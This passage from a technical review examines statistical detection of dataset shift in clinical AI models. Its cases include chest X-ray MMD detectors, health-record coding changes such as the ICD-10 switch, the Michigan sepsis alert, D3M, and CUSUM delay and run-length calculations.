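Pereira, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution-based detection of radiographic changes in pneumonia patterns*, varied the share of COVID-19 cases directly. They used X-rays showing signs of pneumonia, taken in hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain from April to June 2020. Of these, 1,374 came from patients with COVID-19 and 2,072 from patients who had tested negative. Like Kore and colleagues, they used MMD to compare autoencoder features.

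The distance of a single image from the COVID-negative reference images identified COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.47, no better than guessing. With groups of 50 images, MMD reached an AUC of 0.94. COVID-19 pneumonia shares its features with other pneumonias, but some patterns are more common in it, and a group of images can reveal that difference.

The team then simulated a stream of patients with a 100-image test window. The detector raised no alarm when about a quarter of the images showed COVID-19, but it raised one at the 5% level when about three-quarters did. By the inverse-square rule, detecting a share of 10% as reliably as a share of 75% would take about 56 times as many images, or 5,600, and a correspondingly large reference window. This estimate is rough because it rests on one simulated stream.

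The share at Trillium would have been even lower, because its windows also included patients without pneumonia. If a fifth of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and a quarter of those cases are COVID-19, only 5% of the images show COVID-19. A late alarm with 500 images per window is therefore unsurprising.

Pereira and colleagues also tried a reference window of pre-pandemic X-rays from a single hospital in the same network. Every test window then exceeded the alarm threshold, even those with no COVID-19 cases, because the hospitals' images differed.

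### Artificial changes in the patient mix

Kore and colleagues also created shifts by "enriching" the test window with one group of patients. In a 40% enrichment with men, 40% of the test images are of men, and the other 60% come from the usual mix of patients. If half of all patients are men, men's share of the test images rises to 0.6 × 50% + 40% = 70%. In general, if a group makes up a share p of the patients, an enrichment of e raises its share by e × (1 − p).

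The table below shows the enrichments that the combined detector needed with 4,000 images per window, assuming that half the patients are men. The last column shows how many patients per window a hospital would need to detect the same change 80% of the time by counting its records.

| Group | Enrichment detected | Change in the group's share | Patients needed for a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 5% | 6% to 11% | 540 |
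| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 62% to 73% | 260 |
| Inpatients | 30% | 57% to 70% | 220 |
| Men | 40% | 50% to 70% | about 100 |

"Detected" here means that the p-value, averaged over ten repetitions, fell below 0.05. For a simple test of averages, this corresponds to a detection rate of about 75%, so the comparison with the counts is reasonably fair. With 500 images per window, the average p-value for men never fell below 0.1, even at an enrichment of 50%. Some single tests could still have raised an alarm, but a hospital could not rely on them.

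The smallest enrichment was 5%, and the team reports no test at 0%, so the experiment does not measure the false-alarm rate. The other groups provide an indirect check, because at low enrichments nearly all of their test images had the usual mix and the detector raised no alarm.

Kore and colleagues could not explain why the groups differed so much. They first suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect, but inpatients, the most common type of patient, were easier to detect than outpatients, who made up only 19%. The definition of MMD suggests an answer. Because the usual mix is the same in both windows, it cancels out, which leaves

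MMD between the windows = change in the group's share × MMD between the group and all other patients

The first factor is larger for rare groups, since the same enrichment changes their share more. The second depends on how different the group's X-rays look. A 30% enrichment raises the share of outpatients by 24 percentage points and that of inpatients by only 13, yet the detector caught the increase in inpatients more easily. By this formula, outpatients' X-rays must differ from everyone else's at most about half as much as inpatients' do. One likely reason is that staff often X-ray bedridden patients with portable machines. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that relied on markers of portable X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

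A change of about 5 percentage points in the share of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to be detected, compared with 11 for patients aged 65 and over, so the younger patients' X-rays probably differ from everyone else's more than twice as much as the older patients' do. Young adults also tend to have fewer of the 14 findings, which would change the model's outputs and make the increase in their share partly a prevalence shift.

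Medical Xpress (2024) describes X-ray models that could predict a patient's gender, age and race, so the weak result for men doesn't mean that X-rays contain little information about sex. With a self-supervised encoder, Roschewitz and colleagues needed 1,000 test images to detect a 26-point fall in the share of women. By the inverse-square rule, they would need about 1,700 images to detect a 20-point change, less than half of what Kore and colleagues used. Kore and colleagues' autoencoder is a plausible cause of the difference, because it learns to rebuild the whole image and isn't trained specifically to separate men from women.

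*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) also found autoencoder features unreliable, though for detecting unfamiliar images rather than a change in patient mix. Features trained to tell similar images from dissimilar ones worked better. In the paper's simulation, a CUSUM monitor detected a change from adults' to children's X-rays within a day, but that change is much more visible than a change in the share of men.

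### Counting recorded attributes

Counting the men in patient records takes 100 patients to detect a rise from 50% to 70% men, while the combined detector needed 4,000 images. With 4,000 records per window, a count could detect a rise from 50% to 53%. At Trillium's average volume, 100 X-rays arrive in less than a day and 4,000 in a month. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays each working day would need one week to collect enough for the count and 40 weeks for the combined detector.

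Monitoring ten attributes at once, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the number of patients needed from 100 to only about 170. Counting also shows staff which attribute changed, whereas an MMD alarm leaves them to look for the cause. A small clinic should therefore count patients by sex, age group, patient type and machine before it considers an image-based detector for changes in these attributes.

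Counts from hospital records would not have been enough in early 2020, because the records had no entry for the new disease to compare with the previous year. A hospital might have noticed a change in the weekly number of X-rays, because other visits fell, but it could not have learned from that number that the lungs looked different. Records can also lack patient attributes. Trillium does not collect race or ethnicity, so Ahluwalia and colleagues had to estimate ancestry from patients' names. A monitoring system can use both records and images. *CheXstray* (2022), for example, combines patient demographics and imaging metadata with statistics from the images.

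Counts can also show when the sample used to check a model's accuracy no longer matches the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a model's alerts each month on 90 men and 10 women, in proportion to its patients. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, an error rate of 9%. If women became 90% of the patients and the hospital kept its old sample, it would still measure 9%, while the true rate would be about 19%. (The article prints 9.8% and 23%, which do not match its own counts.) The hospital could see that the sample needed changing by counting its patients by recorded sex.

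Kore and colleagues also see a "hint of inequity" in the unequal detection of patient groups, reporting differences between young and old patients and between men and women. The difference between men and women is probably small or due to chance. For each sex, "all other patients" means the other sex, so the second factor in the formula is the same for both, and only unequal shares could make one easier to detect.

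The difference in sensitivity between age groups is more serious. If patients aged 65 and over rose from 62% to 70% of patients, the combined detector would probably miss the change, although counting them would detect it with about 550 patients per window. A hospital that re-evaluated its model only after an image alarm would respond to a small influx of young adults but not to a larger one of older patients. Lowering the alarm threshold would not remove this difference, because it would also make the detector more sensitive to young patients and raise more false alarms. Counting each age group separately would avoid the problem, because a count's sensitivity does not depend on how distinctive the group's X-rays look.

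## Changes of coding, software and practice in health records

Counting patients by recorded attributes is an easy way to monitor a model, but it works only while the records keep the same meaning. An entry in an electronic health record depends on the patient, but also on the software, the list of codes and the staff who decided to take the measurement. Hospitals usually replace software and code lists for everyone at once on a planned date, so the data can change overnight even if the patient population does not.

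Such changes make good tests for shift detectors because they are real, not simulated, and their dates are on record. The best-studied are a Boston hospital's switch to new bedside software in 2008 and the American switch to new diagnosis codes on 1 October 2015. The first wave of COVID-19 in spring 2020 also has a known date, but it changed the patients and how staff worked at the same time.

### New bedside software in 2008

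MIMIC-III is a public collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different item numbers for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

Most users of MIMIC-III can't see how this affects a model, because the public version hides the calendar years to protect patients. Researchers therefore mix all the years when they divide the data into training and test sets. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) got permission to use the real years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. Their models used the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year, the team retrained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

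One version of the models used 181 raw item numbers. Another used 68 groups that experts defined by clinical meaning, so both heart-rate items fell in the same group. The largest drop in the table is the fall in AUC from the first test year, 2003, to the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUC, raw items | Average AUC, clinical groups | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
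| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A model that uses raw items treats a heart rate recorded under a new item number as missing. Yearly retraining did not fix this quickly, probably because the old records still far outnumbered the new ones. Only GRU-D, which has a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data. Automatically grouping the items by their text descriptions helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but not the other two models.

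Some of the remaining 0.06 drop for the random forest may be chance. The study had 21,877 stays, or about 1,800 a year. If 8% of the patients died, a model that never got worse would still score about 0.03 lower, on average, in the worst of nine later years than in the first year.

The hospital would not have needed a shift detector to find this change, and Nestor and colleagues did not run one. Nearly every intensive-care stay has a heart rate recorded. If 99% of stays record it as item 211, the chance that two unrelated stays in a row lack that item is one in 10,000. A script that counts how often each input arrives would have raised an alarm within hours and identified the missing item.

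The script should count how often each item is recorded, as well as check for items that disappear. In 2004, four years before the new software, staff suddenly began recording one of the blood-pressure items much more often. A check for missing codes would not have detected this change, because the item existed both before and after it.

### The switch to ICD-10

American hospitals and insurers record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In October 2015 they moved from the ninth revision (14,567 codes) to the tenth (71,486 codes by 2017). Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, followed the change in the insurance claims of more than 18 million people. In the first month, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes, so anyone could have seen the switch by looking at a handful of claims.

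Shifts that remain after the codes are converted are a harder problem. Only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one equivalent, so most users sort both sets into broader categories and compare those. Ellis and colleagues tested three such systems. The 19 broadest categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system, hardly changed. In the two finer systems, with 127 and 282 categories, about 16% of the categories rose or fell by at least 20% on the day of the switch. These are some of the largest changes in the 127-category system, which the US government uses to divide money among health insurers.

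| Category | Change in October 2015 |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | +132% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92% |
| Diabetes without complications | −19% |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | −32% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −55% |

Heart attacks appeared to increase in the 127-category system because it had begun to count a milder type under that heading. They did not become more common, and the 282-category system, which had always counted the milder type, showed no meaningful change. The diabetes figures changed because the new list has single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar. Under the old list, a doctor would have entered two separate codes, which the software would not necessarily have connected.

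An insurer comparing monthly rates would have needed about 9,800 members in each window to detect the diabetes jump 80% of the time. For heart attacks, which are much rarer, it would have needed about 170,000, even though the relative change was larger. A detector that pools many categories into one test might do better or worse, depending on how much weight it gives the rare ones.

Some of the change came after the first day. Diabetes with acute complications rose by only 3% in October 2015 but by another 24% over the following 26 months, compared with its earlier trend. Staff may have taken time to learn the new codes. A hospital that ignores alarms only in the month of a coding change can therefore still have a problem two years later.

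Coding can also change without an official date. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found little change in seven of eight groups of mental health diagnoses. In the eighth, which covers psychoses other than schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, the recorded rate fell although the illness had probably not become rarer. The study indicates that the search terms in the software clinicians use to find codes can affect which code they choose. A software company could therefore change how common a disease appears by updating its search function.

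Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, asked whether a comparison without labels would find the switch in MIMIC-IV, a later collection from the same Boston hospital. Using 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, they sorted all the old and new codes into common categories, then measured how much the data differed between every pair of years. Separately, they trained a model on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested it on every other year.

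The data fell into two groups of years, roughly before and after the switch, and the models did best when trained and tested on years from the same group. The break appeared around 2014 instead of 2015 because the public data give each admission's year only to within about a year.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues report p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the match between the two patterns. Those p-values treat the 12 years as interchangeable, but neighbouring years resemble each other for many reasons. Cutting each sequence of years in two at a random point would put the two cuts within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The known date of the coding change is better evidence than the p-values, though it is slightly imprecise because MIMIC-IV publishes dates in three-year groups and the break lies close to the boundary between two of them. The team repeated the analysis with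 the three-year groups and reached the same main conclusions.

Broad categories changed in the Boston data, whereas Ellis and colleagues found them stable, probably because the Boston data also include procedure codes. Several of the largest changes were in those codes, for example in imaging. Because the Boston analysis looked at the whole period in hindsight, it shows that the shift is visible without labels, but not how soon a monitor would have raised an alarm.

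### Tests that doctors order on suspicion

A laboratory value is in the record only because someone ordered the test. In a study of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia, *Hidden in plain sight: bias towards sick patients*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that patients with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. Hospitals collect most routine samples early in the morning, so a test at another hour often means that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day of an order sometimes predicts death better than the test result does.

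A missing value therefore carries information that models can use, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also notes. For each measurement, the models of Nestor and colleagues received two extra numbers, which recorded whether staff had taken it in that hour and how long ago they had last taken it. This can improve predictions, but it also makes them depend on the staff's habits.

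Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients are seriously ill, and that doctors order a lactate test for 80% of these and for 10% of the others. Then 17% of all patients have a lactate result, and 47% of those are seriously ill. Now the hospital adds lactate to the standard set of tests on admission. Every patient has a result, and only 10% of them are seriously ill. A model that used the presence of a result to predict serious illness will overestimate the risk of most patients, even though the patients have not changed.

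Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that standard order sets can have this effect. A weekly count of lactate tests would reveal it immediately. If doctors instead slowly became more cautious, and the share of patients tested rose from 17% to 20%, the same count would need about 2,600 patients per window to detect the change.

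Incentives can also change which diagnoses are recorded. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of new American codes and payment rules for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell, presumably because hospitals now coded milder cases. After such a change, even a monitor that has labels can give misleading results. It might show a model missing more sepsis than before when only the definition used in practice has widened.

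Many small changes can add up over the years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. The share of patients it flagged rose by six percentage points.

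If that share had started at 30%, a comparison with the original period would need about 960 patients per window to detect the rise. Comparing each quarter with the one before would mean detecting a change of less than 0.2 points, which would need more than a million patients per window. The choice of reference window matters far more than the choice of test when changes are slow.

### A decade of records from seven Toronto hospitals

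In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on the records of 143,049 patients in the general medicine wards of seven Toronto-area hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. Two of the hospitals belong to Trillium, where Kore and colleagues got their X-rays. The detector monitored a model that predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs such as laboratory tests and blood transfusions.

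The detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs. The team chose this method because it did best on artificial shifts, made by adding noise or swapping columns. They then tested it on real differences between groups, hospitals and time periods.

| Change | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | yes, and stronger for younger groups |
| Men or women only | no |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | yes |
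| Model from community hospitals used in academic ones | yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used in community ones | no |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | no |
| COVID-19, whole period | no |
| COVID-19, April 2020 | yes |

The detector can find a shift between hospital types in only one direction, even though the patients differ equally in both, because it uses only the model's predictions and each direction has a different model. The model from the academic hospitals apparently gave similar predictions for both groups of patients, while the model from the community hospitals did not.

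The missing troponin alarm has a similar explanation. Older versions of this test were rarely positive except in heart attacks, while newer ones can be positive in many other conditions. If the model gave troponin little weight among its 91 inputs, its predictions would hardly change. The missed shift would then be harmless for this model, but not for one that diagnoses heart attacks. In any case, the hospitals' laboratories knew the date of the upgrade, February 2015, and could have told whoever ran the model.

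The BNP and D-dimer changes are more worrying, because the number of tests changed and the model got worse for some patients. AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for diseases of the digestive system after the D-dimer change. The small error margins on these figures only describe how much the results varied across five training runs of the same model. They leave out the chance variation between patients, which can be large when a subgroup contains few deaths.

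Subasri and colleagues also used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, and say that this let them pinpoint the shifts. Their dates for the laboratory test changes are inconsistent. One sentence puts the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, and the next reverses them. A short window can detect a brief change that a long one dilutes. For COVID-19, the comparison over the whole period found nothing, but the moving window raised an alarm in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

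Short windows also contain few patients. Counting each patient once, the seven hospitals together contributed about 510 every two weeks, and a single hospital about 70. With 70 patients, a count of those given a BNP test could detect a fall from 50% to about 27%, but not a much smaller fall.

The study also tested whether alarms are a good signal for updating the model. In a replay of data from March 2019 to August 2020, updating after an alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings used a 1% significance level, 1,000 hospital stays per test and the previous 60 days of data for retraining. At that level, about 550 daily tests would produce five or six false alarms on average even with no shift. The main article doesn't report a measured false-alarm rate. An unnecessary update may do little harm, but it carries some risk, because the team also found that training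 for too long made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The article reports that updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged, which is probably a misprint. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, but the article elsewhere reports that it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for five groups of diagnoses, including those it predicted worst. The team also seems to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months in which it measured the gain, which would overstate the gain a hospital should expect.

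### D3M and the attempt to ignore harmless shifts

Most of these detectors raise an alarm at any difference, harmful or not. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes D3M, a method meant to react only when the model gets worse. Like Detectron, it uses unusual disagreement between models on new data as the warning sign.

D3M replaces the network's last layer with one that gives a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single output.

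1. It draws a random batch of reference cases and, for each case, picks many alternative predictions from that range.
2. For each set of alternative predictions, it calculates the share of cases that differ from the model's normal prediction, and keeps the largest share.
3. It repeats this for many batches to learn how large the disagreement usually gets.
4. In use, it does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the reference values.

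Detectron has to train new classifiers for every test and needs the original training data to do it. D3M needs neither, which matters to a hospital that may not keep or share patient records. However, D3M draws its alternative predictions separately for each case, so in practice it mostly measures the model's average uncertainty. Like the confidence measure of Guan and Zhou, it will not raise an alarm when the model is wrong but highly confident.

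The paper tests D3M on the three natural shifts that Ginsberg and colleagues used. The figures after the ± sign show how much the detection rate varied across ten separately trained monitors.

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 | 82% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 83% |
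| Pathology slides | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 | 96% |

The averages over ten monitors look competitive, but a hospital would train only one. On the heart-disease records, that monitor might nearly always detect the shift or usually miss it, and the hospital couldn't tell which without a known shift to test on.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* also uses a 10% significance level for D3M in this comparison. Its rates for the output-based detector, the classifier test and the trained-kernel MMD are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%, so they probably come from the earlier study. The looser threshold makes detection easier for D3M. By a rough calculation, its 74% detection rate on the photographs would be about 61% at the 5% level.

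The more interesting test used hospital records over time. The task was again to predict death within 14 days in general medicine. The paper does not name the dataset, but it may well overlap with the Toronto study's, since the task is the same and two clinicians, Amol Verma and Fahad Razak, co-wrote both papers. The team trained a model on records from before 2018 and checked each later half-year. The model hardly got worse, so the paper counts every alarm as a false positive. D3M raised few, and the standard detectors raised more. The paper charts the rates without giving the numbers, and it gives the significance level as 10% in the text but 5% in the caption.

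Many of those extra alarms may have been correct detections of harmless shifts, since a hospital's records nearly always change somehow over several half-years. The comparison shows that D3M stayed quiet when there was little to worry about, as intended, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would also have passed this part.

A second experiment was meant to rule that out. The team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with more and more older patients. Performance fell substantially, and D3M and all the other detectors raised the alarm. But nobody needs a detector for this shift, since age is in the record and a rule that flags patients over 52 would catch the first older patient. The experiments leave out the most useful case, a harmful change in records that simple checks miss, such as a slow change in who gets tested.

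The mathematical support for D3M applies to an idealized version. On harmless shifts, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if there is enough training data. But the paper also proves that some harmful shifts are nearly undetectable. If the original model is poor, its alternatives may already disagree so much on familiar data that new data can't increase the disagreement, and the detection rate falls to about the false-alarm rate. D3M would therefore be least reliable for hospitals with weak models, even though they need monitoring most.

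### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic, a health-record software company. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that nurses had complained of too many alerts. A committee that oversees the hospital's AI systems had the authority to act on the problem. Neither this article nor *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021), the letter that made the case well known, reports that a shift detector raised an alarm.

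Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. The model could raise at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
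| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

A simple monitor on the share of patients with an alert would probably have detected the change before the nurses did. That share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case and left that range in week 1, so a monitor could have raised an alarm about two weeks before Michigan's pause. The number of alerts per day didn't leave its usual range until week 2, because the hospitals were emptying at the same time.

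These are pooled figures, and a single hospital's numbers vary more. But a hospital with a well-established rate of 9% needs only about 200 patients to detect a rise to 15% with 80% probability, and a large hospital has that many on a single day.

It is less clear what an alarm would have meant. As hospitals cancelled planned operations, healthier patients stayed away. If those patients would never have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14% by week 3. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from additional alerts. The letter's explanation is that the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, since a fever in April 2020 often meant COVID-19. That would be a change in P(Y|X), which a detector can pick up only because the number of feverish patients changed too.

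Nobody established whether the alerts had become less accurate. The letter calls them spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that COVID-19 patients were often very ill. They add that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. The burden on nurses was enough to justify switching the alert off.

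The alert may also have responded to what doctors did, not only to patients' condition. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a proprietary sepsis tool did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Such a tool depends heavily on what doctors already suspect, so its scores can rise simply because doctors are testing and treating nearly everyone for a new infection.

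Many hospitals now mute repeated sepsis alerts to reduce the load on staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the second version of Epic's model in one regional health system, found that muting lowered the model's AUC to 0.53 because early false alerts suppressed later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Muting would also have hidden some of the excess alerts that Michigan's nurses reported in 2020, so hospitals that mute alerts should count them before muting.

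## Detection delay and run length in continuous monitoring

A hospital that monitors its sepsis alert for shifts repeats the same test every day or week for as long as it uses the model. With enough repetitions, even a strict test will raise a false alarm and a weak one will detect a lasting shift. The important measures of a continuous monitor are therefore how long it usually runs before a false alarm and how soon it detects a real shift.

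### Average run length

SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that if tests are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of α, the average run length (the expected number of tests or observations before a false alarm) is 1/α. At the 5% level, a weekly test therefore raises a false alarm every 20 weeks on average, and a daily test every 20 days. To average one false alarm in five years of weekly tests, a hospital would need a significance level of about 0.4%.

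Individual runs vary widely around this average. With independent 5% tests, half of all monitors raise their first false alarm within 14 tests, but about 8% have raised none after 50. Two hospitals with identical monitors and no shift in their patient populations could therefore have very different false alarm records in the first year.

### CUSUM step by step

A test that uses only the latest window discards evidence from earlier ones. Three windows in a row that each fall just short of the threshold are stronger evidence of a shift than any one of them. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence across windows.

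It needs one number per observation, such as the model's score for each patient. Suppose these numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any shift, and the hospital wants to detect a rise of δ. After each observation X, the monitor updates a running sum C:

new C = max(0, old C + X − δ/2)

Subtracting δ/2 makes the sum drift downwards while nothing has changed. After a rise of δ, the average step becomes +δ/2 and the sum climbs. The maximum resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long normal period can't push it far below zero and delay detection of a later shift. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h.

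Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, works through an example with δ = 0.5 and h = 5.6, which gives an average run length of 200. The sum was zero after sample 7, and the mean rose from sample 11 onwards.

| Sample | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 2.09 | 0.99 | 2.90 |
| Running sum | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.57 | 3.40 | 4.14 | 6.79 |

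The alarm came at sample 13, three samples into the shift. This early detection was lucky, because the true rise was about 0.45 standard deviations but the ten shifted samples in the example happen to average 1.38. With a typical draw, this chart would take about 22 samples to detect the shift.

CUSUM also gives a rough date for the shift, because the sum usually starts its final climb around then. The estimate is the first observation after the sum was last at zero. In this example, that is sample 8, which is three samples too early. Even a rough date helps a hospital, because staff can look up what else changed that week.

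The same method works for yes-or-no data. Each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the shift and its probability before. At the Scottish mammography units, a software upgrade raised the share of women the AI system would have recalled from at most 13% to at least 24%. A monitor set to detect a rise from 13% to 24% would add 0.61 to the sum for each woman the system would recall and subtract 0.14 for each of the others. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per 5,000 exams, or about one a year at a unit with 20 exams per working day, it would take roughly 100 exams to detect the rise. A single test at the 5% level needed about 90 exams to detect it with 80% probability, but repeating that test every week would produce more than two false alarms a year.

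### Delay, run length and information

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Gary Lorden worked out the exchange rate in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, presents the result, the expected delay for very long run lengths is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / information per observation

The information is the average evidence that one observation adds after the shift. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) defines it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the observation is under the new distribution than under the old one. For a mean shift of δ standard deviations, it equals δ²/2. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the delay as the evidence a monitor needs divided by the evidence each observation adds. To keep false alarms as rare as one in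 γ observations, the monitor needs ln γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm.

For a run length of 1,000, the evidence needed is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A shift of half a standard deviation adds 0.125 per observation, so the rule predicts a delay of about 55 observations. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds only 0.005 per observation, so the predicted delay is about 1,380 observations.

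The second figure can't be right for a good monitor. One that ignored the data and raised alarms at random, once per 1,000 observations on average, would "detect" the shift after 1,000. Lorden's rule describes the limit of very long run lengths, and 1,000 is far too short for a shift this small. An approximation by David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) recommends for its simplicity, works much better here. With y = δ × (h + 1.166), it gives

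average run length ≈ (eʸ − y − 1) / (δ²/2)

delay ≈ (e⁻ʸ + y − 1) / (δ²/2)

One chooses the run length, solves the first equation for y and puts the result into the second.

| Average run length | Half a standard deviation: Lorden's rule | Half: Siegmund | A tenth: Lorden's rule | A tenth: Siegmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 31 | 1,380 | 243 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 49 | 1,840 | 605 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 67 | 2,300 | 1,046 |

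Tables in *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics software, are consistent with the figure of 31. They list a delay of 28.8 for a run length of 737 and a delay of 36.7 for a run length of 2,072.

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection of the larger shift by only 18 more observations, but it more than doubles the delay for the smaller shift. The result for the larger shift suggests that a monitor meant for large shifts should have a very strict threshold.

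In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no method can do better than CUSUM by Lorden's standard, which judges a monitor by its average delay when the shift comes at the worst moment (for CUSUM, when its sum is at zero). The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the shift are known. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) compared CUSUM with Shiryaev–Roberts, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting date instead of keeping only the best one. Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal when a shift comes after a long history of false alarms, which is closer to the situation of a hospital that has run a monitor for years. But the difference between the two methods was significant only for small shifts.

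Choosing δ, the shift a monitor is designed to detect, matters more than choosing between these two methods. With a run length of 10,000, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations detects a shift of 0.5 after about 87 observations, compared with 49 for a CUSUM designed for 0.5. For a shift of 0.1, the CUSUM designed for 0.5 takes about 1,490 observations, compared with 605 for the one designed for 0.1. A hospital that doesn't know what size of shift to expect should design the monitor for the smallest shift it cares about. Watching for falls as well as rises takes a second sum, and each sum needs twice the run length to keep the overall run length the same. At an overall run length of 1,000, this raises the delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations from 31 observations to about 36.

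All these delays assume independent observations and a known baseline. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that such charts come from manufacturing, where engineers control data collection and the data are much more uniform than in a hospital.

### Waiting for a window to fill

A two-sample test adds its own delay, because it can't raise an alarm until the window is full. Suppose a monitor averages the scores of 500 patients at a time and tests each average at the 5% level for a rise above a known baseline. Without a shift, its average run length is 20 windows, or 10,000 patients. On average, a shift starts halfway through a window, so 250 patients pass before the test runs. If the shift starts late in the window, the test will often miss it, and the monitor must wait for 500 more patients.

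For a shift of half a standard deviation, the total delay averages about 325 patients, compared with 49 for CUSUM at the same run length. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it is about 710, compared with 605. Large windows therefore greatly delay the detection of big, sudden changes such as a software fault, but add little delay for small ones, where any method has to collect hundreds of cases.

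MMD needs a batch of cases because it compares groups, and AUC and the difference in error rates between two groups of patients also need a batch. A CUSUM can run on the batch results, using one number per window, but it still has to wait for each window to fill.

### KAISEN: 48 simulated shifts in fairness

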